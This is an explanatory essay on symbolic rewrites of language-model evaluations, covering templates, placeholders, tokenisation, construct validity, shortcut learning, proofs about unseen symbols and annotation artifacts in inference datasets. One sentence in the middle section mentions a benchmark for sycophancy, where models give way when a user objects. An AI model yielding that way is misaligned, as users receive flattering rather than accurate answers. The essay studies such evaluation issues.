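# How replacing natural language with symbolic tokens changes what an evaluation measures

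## What it means to replace words with symbols in a test

Language models are computer programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Researchers test them with sets of questions and score the answers. One ongoing concern is that a model may answer correctly because the words are familiar. To guard against this, researchers often write a *symbolic version* of the task, in which they replace some or all of the meaningful words with symbols that have no relevant meaning of their own, such as letters, invented words or strings of arbitrary characters.

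*MMLU-SR* (2024), a rewritten edition of a widely used set of exam questions, assumes, like many such tests, that a model that truly reasons should do equally well when the key symbols are replaced. The reasoning is that the tie between a word and its meaning is arbitrary, since "chien" serves French speakers as well as "dog" serves English speakers. But French speakers have had a lifetime of practice with "chien", while an English speaker who first meets the word in an exam has had none and may make mistakes that have little to do with reasoning about dogs. Whether a lower score on the symbolic version counts against a model's reasoning therefore depends on exactly what the rewrite changed.

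### One question in four versions

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Free prose | Anna was late for her train, so on the doorstep she pressed the key into Tom's hand. He wandered off to the garden to look at the tomatoes. Where is the key? |
| Template | Anna handed Tom the key. Tom went to the garden. Where is the key? |
| Placeholders | X handed Y the Z. Y went to the W. Where is the Z? |
| Random strings | Qvx7 handed Lr2k the bwt9. Lr2k went to the zp4m. Where is the bwt9? |

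In free prose, a solver has to work out that "he" is Tom, that pressing something into someone's hand means giving it to them, and that the train and the tomatoes don't matter. General knowledge about keys helps, because people carry them in their pockets. But it can also mislead, because keys turn up in doors more often than in gardens, and a solver that relies on association alone may well answer that this key is in the door.

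A *template* is a fixed frame with slots for words from a list, here two people, an object and a place. Collections of generated story questions such as bAbI work this way. The templated version drops the pronoun and the spare detail. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, point out that templated language has relatively few pronouns, only those its writers thought to include. Every question also has the same structure, with the answer always at the end of the second sentence, so a solver that picks up this pattern can ignore Anna, Tom and the key.

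*Placeholders* are generic labels such as X, term1 or entity7. When they replace the nouns, a solver can no longer connect keys with doors. It can still use the verbs, so it knows that handing something over passes it on. Grammar also gives clues, since "went to the W" shows that W is a place. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) discusses an old nonsense sentence, "The gostak distims the doshes". From word order, word endings and small words like "the", a reader can infer that doshes are countable and that a gostak can distim them. A solver can also still read the answer off the end of the second sentence.

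*Random strings* give the solver the same relations as placeholders do, but they add the clerical work of keeping four odd strings apart and copying one correctly. *Nonce words* fall between random strings and real words. They are invented words, like "wumpus", that look as if they could belong to the language but have no established meaning.

### Renaming, generating and formalising

People use "symbolic" for at least three different operations on a test, and results about one do not necessarily apply to the others.

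Renaming swaps words in an existing question and leaves the rest unchanged. A *naming* is one complete assignment of new names to old words, such as Anna to X, Tom to Y, key to Z and garden to W. Logic and programming define exactly when renaming is harmless. *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) divides a vocabulary into interchangeable tokens, such as the variables in a formula, and tokens with a fixed identity. A renaming may shuffle the interchangeable tokens, one for one, but must leave the others alone. This is why λx.x+1 and λy.y+1 are the same function, which adds one to its input. Interchangeable symbols are easy to identify in a formula, but in an English story someone has to judge which words are interchangeable. "Anna" and "Tom" are fairly safe to rename, but replacing the key with a cat makes the answer less certain, because a cat can move on its own.

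Researchers also differ in how many words they replace. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses some sentences in which invented words replace the eligible content words and others in which only one noun, verb or adjective changes. Function words, punctuation and word order stay the same. In the Anna story, it matters a lot which words are replaced, because a solver needs the meaning of "handed" far more than the meaning of "key".

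Generating questions from a template is different from replacing words with symbols. It turns one question into many, and the words in them may be ordinary. One template in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) asks for the combined length of the remoras (a kind of suckerfish) attached to a large sea animal, as a percentage of the animal's length. It consists of a prompt with slots, the permitted values for each slot (ten first names, three animals, ranges of numbers) and a formula for the answer. The formula simplifies to 100 divided by a ratio that can only be 4, 5, 10, 20 or 25. The right answer to every problem from the template is therefore one of five percentages, which nobody would notice from a single problem.

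The term "symbolic" can be misleading. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) makes "symbolic templates" from grade-school mathematics problems, but fills the slots with common names of people, foods and currencies, so the finished problems contain no meaningless symbols. They test whether a model can handle new variants of a known problem, not whether it can handle problems without familiar words.

Translation into formal notation goes further than either. In first-order logic, the standard notation for statements about objects and their relations, the story might become:

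- Gave(anna, tom, key)
- WentTo(tom, garden)
- ∀x ∀y ∀z (Gave(x, y, z) → Has(y, z))
- ∀x ∀z ∀p ((Has(x, z) ∧ WentTo(x, p)) → In(z, p))

The sign ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". Substituting anna, tom and key into the third line gives the conclusion that Tom has the key, and substituting tom, key and garden into the fourth gives the conclusion that the key is in the garden. The last two lines appear nowhere in the story. Whoever translated it had to add them, and did so rather carelessly, because they leave out time. If Tom had visited the garden before Anna gave him the key, the same four lines would still imply that the key is in the garden.

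*Draft-and-Prune* (2026), on the automatic translation of reasoning problems into logic, lists several difficulties: ambiguous reference, the scope of words like "every", negation, modality (what may or must be so) and unstated background knowledge. For example, a translation rule in *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) turns "He is fluffy" into Fluffy(Moriarty), which requires working out who "he" is first. A model given the formal version does not have to do this part of the language understanding. Renaming leaves that work to the model, because the sentences are still in English.

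### Why a meaningless symbol still has a history

A person reading "zp4m" for the first time has no memories of it, but the situation is less simple for a language model because of how it takes in text.

The model's software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which may be whole words or fragments of words. It chooses the cuts by frequency in a large body of text, not by meaning. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o: "glass" stays whole, "glitter" becomes "gl" and "itter", and "glisten" becomes "g" and "listen". The model then looks up each token's *embedding*, a long list of numbers gradually adjusted during training to improve the model's predictions. A token starts from the same list of numbers in every text, as *Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) explains.

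A token's embedding can already contain part of an answer. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Context Algebra* that the embedding of "Queen" encodes the attribute female and that of "108" encodes divisibility by two. Even the embedding of a placeholder such as X reflects all its uses in the training text, including those in algebra lessons and on treasure maps. Işık and Li attribute models' sensitivity to names to each token having its own learned representation.

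Even random strings can carry associations from real words, because the tokeniser breaks unfamiliar strings into familiar pieces. Among the invented Italian words that Chen and colleagues examine, "silargloipe" is split into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", while "mesetta" is split into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian diminutive ending. Models that read single characters can also pick up such associations. In *Signal in Noise*, Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues (2022) found that one such model represented random strings ending in "s" as closer to English words than most other random strings, arguably because "s" marks the plural.

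A history of use does not necessarily affect the score. Chen and colleagues conclude that current models make little use of the word fragments that guide human readers. A tester therefore has to check whether the history affects the score.

Researchers can build a model for which symbols have no prior meaning. Huang and colleagues represented each token with a random list of numbers that stayed the same within a text but changed between texts. Such a model must treat "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" as equally probable, because consistently swapping letters turns one into the other. Todd and colleagues got a similar effect by reassigning the meanings of tokens in every training sequence, so the model had no lasting meanings to learn. Both methods change the model or its training. A tester who only edits the questions given to an ordinary model can choose symbols whose associations from training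 are less relevant to the test, but those symbols will still have some associations.

### Constructs, shortcuts and partial input

Psychologists call the ability that a test is meant to measure the *construct*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a person's height, which can be measured directly, with an ability such as mathematical reasoning, which can be observed only through performance on tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the phenomenon of interest from the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim that researchers make from the score. For the Anna story, these might be keeping track of where things are, answering the question, the share of answers that match exactly, and the claim that a model can follow a simple narrative. Construct validity is the degree to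 which the score supports the claim. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that many benchmarks never clearly establish that success on them requires the ability in question.

A model can often answer test questions correctly without the reasoning the testers have in mind by using a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the answer in the test data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network learns to use position. Testing it on more pictures with the same arrangement won't reveal this, but testing it on a star in a moon's corner will.

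The template version of the Anna story has a positional shortcut of this kind, which is to read the end of the second sentence. It might also have a *lexical shortcut*, one that depends on particular words. If whoever wrote the word lists liked sensible stories, spades would mostly end up in gardens and milk in kitchens, and a solver could match object to place without reading who handed what to whom. Giving the objects and places new names in each story removes the lexical shortcut completely but leaves the positional one in place.

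To find shortcuts, researchers often use a *partial-input baseline*, a model that gets only part of each item. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe reducing every training and test example to the chosen part, then training and testing a new model on what is left. If a model that sees only "Where is the spade?" often answers correctly, the test can be partly solved without the stories. Failure is weaker evidence that a test has no shortcuts, as Feng and colleagues stress, because a pattern may be visible only in the full input. A question-only model could score at chance on a set of stories that can still be solved with the positional shortcut. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) notes that models which see only the answer options sometimes succeed by recalling facts or eliminating options, so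 success is not always a sign of cheating.

### Two ways to miss the construct

A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, or its scores can vary with something irrelevant to that ability. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick called these threats *construct underrepresentation* and *construct-irrelevant variance*, and held that both are present in every assessment. Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. A history exam written in difficult prose lowers the scores of poor readers who know their history, while a reading test with a famous passage raises the scores of people who already know the passage. Messick considered validity a property of what people take a score to mean, not of the test itself.

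If the stories in which spades go to gardens are meant to measure the understanding of short everyday narratives, the lexical shortcut adds irrelevant variance by making the scores too high. To remove it, a thorough tester replaces all the content words, verbs included: "Qvx7 drelled Lr2k the bwt9. Lr2k sworped to the zp4m. Where is the bwt9?" Now nobody can answer, so the tester adds two rules. Whoever gets drelled a thing has it, and when someone who has a thing sworps to a place, the thing is in that place too. The question is answerable again, and the shortcut no longer works. But the rules now supply knowledge that the solver used to need, namely that handing someone a thing gives it to them and that things people carry move with them. A model without this knowledge can get full marks, so the replacement that removed the irrelevant variance also stopped the test from measuring an important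 part of understanding everyday narratives.

If the test were instead meant to measure deduction from stated rules, the symbolic version would lack nothing essential, and the everyday knowledge in the original would be the contamination. Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". His example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of broader mathematical competence. Researchers who say only that they want to test "reasoning" have not yet decided whether everyday knowledge is part of what they want to measure.

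The strings may make the test harder for irrelevant reasons, such as a model losing track of "zp4m" or miscopying it. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately, which would be easy to do here by asking the model to repeat the strings.

A related problem comes up in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of models to give way when a user objects. Editing a prompt to change the feature under study often changes another feature too, so the score reflects both. The remedy is to add the version missing from the original design, so that each feature can change while the other stays fixed. In the table, moving from the top row to the bottom one removes a pronoun, some unneeded detail and all the familiar names, and adds a fixed sentence pattern and some awkward strings. An intermediate version in ordinary words, such as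 "Maria handed Paul the lamp", would help separate the effect of different words from the effect of meaningless ones.

The *natural-symbolic gap* is the score on the natural version of a set of items minus the score on the symbolic version. Without intermediate versions, the gap is hard to interpret because it doesn't show which source of success or failure has changed. A fall from 90 per cent to 60, for example, could mean that the model has lost an association it relied on, lost knowledge that is part of the ability being tested, or just has trouble processing the strings. A gap of zero could be a loss and a gain that cancel out.

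## When the replacement leaves the problem unchanged

Comparing scores on natural questions with scores on their symbolic versions makes sense only if both versions pose the same problem. A replacement is *structure-preserving* when the same solution steps, carried out with the new names, lead to the corresponding answer. In the story of the key, Tom has the key and is in the garden, so the key must be in the garden. The same steps work with placeholders. Y has the Z and is at the W, so the Z must be at the W. In other questions, a step depends on a word that the tester has deleted.

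### Templates, wildcards and one-to-one substitution

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise account of harmless replacement. Its templates are strings in which some positions hold ordinary symbols and others hold *wildcards*, written α, β and so on. A *substitution map* replaces each wildcard with an ordinary symbol. The map must be *injective*, meaning that different wildcards receive different symbols, and the new symbols must not already occur in the template. For example, the template ααβST matches QQRST. It does not match QQQST, where α and β have both become Q, or QQSST, where β has become S, which the template already contains.

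In a *template task*, each template has a label, which is the right answer for every string that matches it. The simplest example has two templates, αα with the label +1 (for "same") and αβ with the label −1 (for "different"). The training data might be AA and BB with +1, and AB and BA with −1. The test uses CC and CD. What a model has learned about A or B won't help it with these strings, so it has to compare the symbols in the two positions. A model *generalises on unseen symbols* if it gives the right label, within a small error, to every string that matches a template, whatever symbols the string contains.

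If a tester mistakenly replaces both α and β with C, the template αβ becomes CC. The answer key still has −1, but the right answer is now +1. The answer also changes in a programming example from the paper, where a program sets α to 1, sets β to −1 and prints α. The program should print 1, but if both variables become n, the second assignment overwrites the first and the program prints −1. The same mistake can change the answer in an English story. "Anna handed Tom the key. Anna went to the garden" leaves the key with Tom, but "X handed X the key. X went to the garden" seems to put it in the garden.

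Such collisions can easily happen by accident. If a script draws a name for each of five words independently from a list of 100, nearly one item in ten will contain a repeated name. The rule against symbols that already occur also matters, because the placeholders A and I are English words.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also require the templates of a task to be *disjoint*, so that no string matches two of them. The templates αS and αβ are not disjoint, because QS matches both. If the two templates had different labels, QS would have no single right answer.

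### What networks can do with symbols they have never met

With these definitions, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove three results about networks trained from scratch.

They first consider *fully connected networks*, in which every unit receives a weighted sum of everything in the layer before. Symbols enter such a network through switches, one for "A in position one", one for "A in position two", and so on. Training never turns on the switches for C and D, so the network learns nothing about them. Nothing in the network links "C in position one" and "C in position two" as the same symbol, either. Because training used neither C nor D, swapping their switches in position two alone doesn't change the output on average over the network's random starting weights. But the swap turns CC into CD, so the average output must be the same number, *a*, for both. The right answers are +1 and −1, so at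 least one of the squared errors (*a* − 1)² and (*a* + 1)² is 1 or more. A network that always outputs 0 does equally well, and no amount of training data helps.

The proof depends heavily on the switches. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, call this "a pathological input scheme" and report that fully connected networks do generalise to unseen symbols under conventional settings. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, explain how. They represent each symbol by a random list of numbers, so a new symbol is a new point in a space that the trained weights already cover. Four units are then enough to compute

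f = |S(z₁ + z₂)| − k · |S(z₁ − z₂)|

where z₁ and z₂ are the two lists, S adds up the entries of a list, and k is a large positive number. If the two symbols are the same, the second term vanishes and f is positive. If they differ, the sum and the difference tend to be of similar size, so a large k usually makes f negative. The probability of this is (2/π) arctan k, or about 94 per cent for k = 10. The formula never uses the identity of either symbol. Networks whose internal representations change a lot during training learn a solution of this kind from few symbols, while those whose representations hardly change need many more.

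A model may therefore fail a test with new tokens because of how the symbols are fed into the network, even when the relation itself is easy to compute.

The second result concerns *transformers*, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer's *attention* component compares the symbols in a text with one another. For a two-symbol string, the comparisons fit in a two-by-two table with a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol. The table for CC has four 1s, and the table for CD has 1s only on the diagonal. The table for AA is the same as the one for CC, so a network that uses this table can treat the two strings alike.

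Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a suitable transformer does so if its training data are plentiful and varied. The error on any string that matches a template is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a small probability of failure that one may choose, and c and C are constants that depend on the task and the network but not on n or ρ. The first term reflects random errors in the training labels, which average out as n grows. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the probability that the most common symbol turns up in a substitution. If 200 symbols are equally likely to fill two wildcards, each turns up one time in 100, so ρ is 100 and √(1/ρ) is 0.1. If the letter A turns up half the time, ρ is at most 2 and √(1/ρ) is at least 0.71, however many examples there are.

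The proof works because the network's prediction for a new string depends on how similar that string is to each training string. CC's similarities to the training strings follow nearly the same pattern as AA's, so the network gives CC roughly the average label of the αα strings. A measure that only counts matching positions would fail to distinguish BB from BC when comparing them with AA, because AA matches neither in any position.

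The theorem covers a one-layer, infinitely wide transformer in which only the last layer learns. It gives an upper bound, so low diversity weakens the guarantee without proving that the model will fail. Still, anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model before testing it on new names should vary the names as well as the number of examples, because a low score may otherwise reflect only a narrow choice of names in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that transformers needed surprisingly many examples even for very simple tasks.

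Boix-Adserà and colleagues' third result applies when the answer is itself a symbol. In the simplest copying task, the template α has the label α, so a model trains on A → A, B → B and C → C, and must then answer D with D. For a transformer with a single attention layer, they prove that as the number of embedding dimensions grows, the first steps of training reduce the error on the training symbols but not on D. Those steps adjust the network along the directions of the embeddings for A, B and C, and the embedding of D is almost perpendicular to all of them when there are very many dimensions. The proof covers only the start of training, but copying also got worse in their experiments as the number of dimensions grew. Adding one trainable number to each attention unit solves the problem by letting the network pass the input's embedding straight to the output.

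Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained small transformers on problems such as "If A then B. A. B?", with written reasoning before the answer, and kept 100 tokens out of training. Standard models failed when a single new token appeared in the question. They left it out of their reasoning or replaced it with a familiar token, and most of their errors were answering "no" when the correct answer was "yes". A model with a copying mechanism and 9,600 different names in training could handle one new token, but not problems in which every name was new.

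Part of the reason is that the embeddings of unused tokens drift together. Training with a standard penalty on large weights shrinks all embeddings a little at each step, and nothing pushes the unused ones apart. For plain gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the distance between two of them by at most 1 − λη + ηr²p, where λ is the strength of the penalty, η the step size, r a limit on the size of the network's final representation, and p the highest probability the model gives either token. Once the model has learned that these tokens never occur, p is close to zero and the factor falls below 1. Two names that look different on the page thus end up with nearly the same embedding. Freezing the embeddings, or resetting them regularly during training, prevented the problem.

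A test that asks for a new symbol as the answer measures copying as well as reasoning. Yes-or-no questions reduce the problem, but a model still has to copy the symbols if it writes out its reasoning.

### How far this applies to pretrained models

Typing a string like "zp4m" into an ordinary language model seldom gives it an unseen token, because the software splits the string into pieces the model already knows. One exception is Google's Gemma 3 family, whose vocabulary of 262,144 tokens includes 99 that Google deliberately left unused. Lazić and colleagues measured how similar the unused tokens' embeddings are to one another, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.78 in the smallest model, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens, and 0.24 in the largest, compared with 0.01. They then fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, where it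 reached about 90 per cent accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as names, but took about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens.

New names made of familiar pieces avoid this collapse but cause other difficulties. In a preliminary experiment, Lazić and colleagues trained small models on names up to a certain number of pieces long. The models handled new names of the same lengths well but did worse on names even one piece longer, which they often cut short. Some also did worse when two long names had the same beginning, like "abcde" and "abcdf".

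Pretraining also supplies some of what an untrained network lacks. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to tell αβα from αββ, the pretrained version did better than one with random starting weights. Some of the pretrained version's attention units already behaved much like the ones the researchers had modified to compare symbols.

Pretrained models can even pick up a template from one example in the prompt. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* with patterns over random letter pairs and punctuation marks. They use the example of "twice x" becoming "x x" to explain why they prefer meaningless symbols. A model that then turns "twice a" into "a a" may have followed the example or used the meaning of "twice" learned in pretraining. If the prompt instead shows "thrice x" becoming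 "x x", only a model that follows the example will answer "thrice a" with "a a". Replacing the word with "GBq3" removes the meaning altogether.

A model can solve a problem correctly under every naming and still give different answers. Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, introduced *alpha-covariance* to measure this consistency. They pose the same problem under many namings, translate the answers back to the original names and count how many different answers remain. The measure is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ. Işık and Li applied it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The model was right 99.73 per cent of the time, yet its alpha-covariance for formulas with five variables was only 0.01. This is possible because many formulas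 have several solutions ("a or b" is true if either is). Only 25.6 per cent of the model's answers matched the reference solution exactly, so counting only those as correct would have badly underestimated it.

The theorems show what can go wrong with new names, but they do not predict the score of a pretrained model, because such a model was trained on a huge variety of names and its training differs from the simplified training in the proofs.

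### Words that carry part of the answer

In a template task, the template determines the label, so it makes no difference which symbols fill the wildcards. In an English question, the words being replaced often affect the answer. For example, the answer to "Anna is Tom's sibling; is she his sister?" is yes, because Anna is usually a woman's name. If the tester replaces only "Anna" with X, "she" still shows that the answer is yes. If the tester replaces the pronoun as well, the question becomes "X is Tom's sibling; is X his sister?", which nobody can answer. With a wildcard α in place of X, the frame has no label, since the answer is yes for Anna and no for Mark.

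The tester can replace Anna with another woman's name, such as Maria, or use X and add the premise that X is female. Like the rules added to the story of the key, this premise stands in for knowledge that the solver previously needed, in this case that Anna is a woman's name. In Işık and Li's terms, women's names are interchangeable here, but first names in general are not.

Other words carry other kinds of information:

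| What the word carries | Original question | After replacement | Premise that restores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | The twins each gave Tom a key. How many keys did he get? | The Xs each gave Tom a key. How many keys did he get? | There are two Xs. |
| A relation that goes both ways | Anna is married to Tom. Is Tom married to Anna? | Anna drells Tom. Does Tom drell Anna? | If one person drells another, the other drells them too. |
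| Type of thing | Anna left the van by the bakery because it needed petrol. What needed petrol? | Anna left the Y by the Z because it needed petrol. What needed petrol? | The Y is a vehicle and the Z is a building. |
| Unit | A rope is 2 metres long. Tom cuts off 50 centimetres. How much is left? | A rope is 2 florps long. Tom cuts off 50 glims. How much is left? | 100 glims make one florp. |

Whether a word can be replaced safely depends on the question. If Tom cuts 1 metre from a length given in metres, "metre" can become "florp" without changing the problem, but if he cuts off 50 centimetres, the solver needs to know how the two units relate. Replacing "sibling" with "sister" can also change a problem, because "Anna is Tom's sibling" implies that Tom is Anna's sibling, while "Anna is Tom's sister" doesn't imply that Tom is Anna's sister. In linguistics puzzles even single letters can matter,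 so experts worked out which letters could change places for the benchmark LingOly-TOO.

### Renaming a problem and adding steps to it

Some rewrites keep the answer but add steps to the reasoning. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiQAte, a benchmark of 1,108 questions, including 300 puzzles about family relations. The people in these puzzles often already have letters for names, and words like "wife" and "brother" show their gender. The researchers rewrote one key statement in each puzzle at two levels of difficulty. "A is the brother of B" becomes "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B" at the first level and "A is the great-grandfather's only grandson's son's sister-in-law's husband of B" at the second.

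Borah and colleagues call their rewrites structure-preserving because each is meant to describe the same family as the original. But the solution steps differ, because the solver must work through a chain of relatives to recover a fact that the original stated directly. The researchers contrast their rewrites with *GSM-Symbolic*, which changes names and numbers but keeps the reasoning fixed.

With a few worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73 per cent of the original puzzles, 68 per cent at the first level and 59 per cent at the second. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted to reason step by step, fell from 59 per cent to 29 and then 24. Borah and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface patterns rather than understanding. But the extra steps could explain much of the decline. A solver that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete two steps about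 90 per cent of the time and six steps about 74 per cent, whether or not the words are familiar. Since the rewrite adds ordinary kinship terms, the decline is not evidence of what happens when familiar words disappear.

Some of the rewrites also change the facts. A sister-in-law's husband need not be a brother, because she may be the sister of one's wife. In another puzzle, V points to a boy and says that he is the son of the only son of V's grandfather, which makes him V's brother. In the harder version, he is the son of the only son of V's "great-grandfather's only grandson". On the natural reading, that grandson is V's father. If V is male, he is that man's only son, so the boy is V's son. GPT-5 gave this answer, but Borah and colleagues counted it as an error because the answer key still listed "brother".

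The same thing happened in one of the benchmark's logic questions. In the original, every game with more than a million sales makes the Top 10, whereas in the rewrite such sales are necessary for a place but don't guarantee one. GPT-5 identified the difference and was again marked wrong.

Two people had checked every rewrite, and their agreement on the family puzzles was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two human solvers scored up to 99 per cent on average, which suggests that either such errors are rare or the solvers read the puzzles as the checkers did. Agreement between people who can see the original is weak evidence that a rewrite is equivalent to it, because they already know what the rewrite is supposed to mean.

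Some of LogiQAte's number puzzles replace digits with the names of planets and other bodies, so 516 becomes "Jupiter Mercury Saturn". Digits are not interchangeable, because each stands for a particular quantity, so nobody could continue the series without a key. With the key, the solver has to decode the names before looking for the pattern, which again adds steps.

### How to check a replacement

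The following procedure tests whether a replacement preserves the structure of a question. It doesn't detect shortcuts, because even a perfect renaming preserves many of them, such as the number of rules in a generated logic problem.

1. Solve the original in writing and note every word and every piece of background knowledge that a step uses, including gender, number, units and whether a relation goes both ways.
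2. Decide which words are interchangeable in this question, and with what. Women's names may form one group and plural objects another. Leave all other words alone.
3. Give each word its own new name, and make sure that the name doesn't occur elsewhere in the question. Apply the change everywhere, including the answer options and the answer key, and check whether pronouns still fit or give something away.
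4. Repeat the written solution with the new names. If a step fails, undo that replacement or add the missing premise, and record the premise as a change to what the question tests. If the solution now needs extra steps, treat the result as a harder question, not as a renamed one.
5. Try several namings, translate the answers back and see whether they are still correct. They needn't be identical if the question has more than one right answer.
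6. Give the new version to someone who has seen neither the original nor the answer key, and ask for every answer that the text allows. For formal problems, use a program that checks proofs or solutions.

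## Answering from single words, and tests with the names removed

Researchers have studied how single words reveal answers, and what happens when names are removed, mainly in tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another or answering questions about news articles.

### How a word comes to predict a label

In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and chooses one of three labels. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it can't be true, and *neutral* if it might be. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch".

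Suppose that a training set has 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 with each label, and that four words occur in them as follows. (The counts are invented.)

| Word in the hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Commonest label and its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outdoors | 240 | 40 | 20 | Entailment, 80% |
| tall | 30 | 190 | 30 | Neutral, 76% |
| sleeping | 40 | 60 | 300 | Contradiction, 75% |
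| the | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | None, 33% each |

The share in the last column estimates p(label | word), the probability of the label given that the hypothesis contains the word. For "sleeping" it is 300/400, or 0.75. A model that ignores the premise and answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping" is right on three quarters of those examples, while a random guess is right one time in three. Training reinforces this rule because each example moves the model towards the correct label, so 300 of the "sleeping" examples move it towards contradiction and 100 move it away. If the word were the only information the model had, the standard training penalty would be lowest when it gave contradiction a probability of 0.75.

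To find such words in real data, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

This is the logarithm of p(label | word) divided by p(label). For "sleeping" and contradiction, the ratio is 0.75 to 0.33, or 2.25, and its natural logarithm is 0.81. A word unrelated to the label, like "the", scores 0. Rare words distort the ranking, because a word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a p(label | word) of 1. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. In the example, this lowers the estimate for the one-off word from 100 per cent to 34 per cent (101/301), and the estimate for "sleeping" from 75 per cent to 57 per cent (400/700).

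Real counts can be even more lopsided than the invented ones. In early experiments on fact-checking data, Suntwal, Paul and colleagues found 34 statements containing the phrase "American Author", 31 of which had the same label (*On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, 2019).

### Guessing the label without the premise

*Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) gave early evidence that models can answer from single words. The models it studied learn from pairs of words whether one is a kind of the other, as a dog is a kind of animal. According to Gururangan and colleagues, the paper showed that such models rely heavily on some words being typical category names. If "animal" comes second in many training pairs and the answer is nearly always yes, a model can learn to answer yes to "animal" whatever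 comes first, even "teapot". This is known as *lexical memorisation*.

Gururangan and colleagues found the same weakness in the two main collections for natural language inference, SNLI and MultiNLI. Crowd workers had written three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. The researchers trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It labelled 67 per cent of SNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34 per cent. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 54 and 52 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the most common label.

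The workers' habits explain much of this. To write something that must be true, they often replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad" that the premise neither confirmed nor ruled out. For a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. The workers' instructions included the "animals outdoors" example, which Gururangan and colleagues think probably started some of these habits. No single word accounts for much of the pattern, and none of the five words most typical of contradictions appears in more than 8 per cent of them.

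Consistently replacing each word with a symbol would remove these clues but keep others, such as the length of the hypothesis and its overlap with the premise. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers apparently wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise in 8.8 per cent of entailments, but in only 0.2 per cent of other pairs.

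To see whether full models used these clues, the researchers divided the test items into Easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93 per cent on the Easy part of SNLI and 73 per cent on the Hard part. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues. But the clues point to the wrong label in Hard items, so a model that gets 73 per cent of them right must also make considerable use of the premise. The Hard items may also be difficult for other reasons.

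Poliak and colleagues (2018) studied ten inference datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that on six of them, a model given only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label. Deleting items that contain clues to the label can introduce new clues. If a tester removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a clue that the answer is not contradiction. Some clues also reflect valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the words across the labels instead.

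### A shortcut that survives renaming

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied a shortcut that doesn't depend on any particular word. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only the premise's words. But the same assumption gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis is still "The actor paid the judge".

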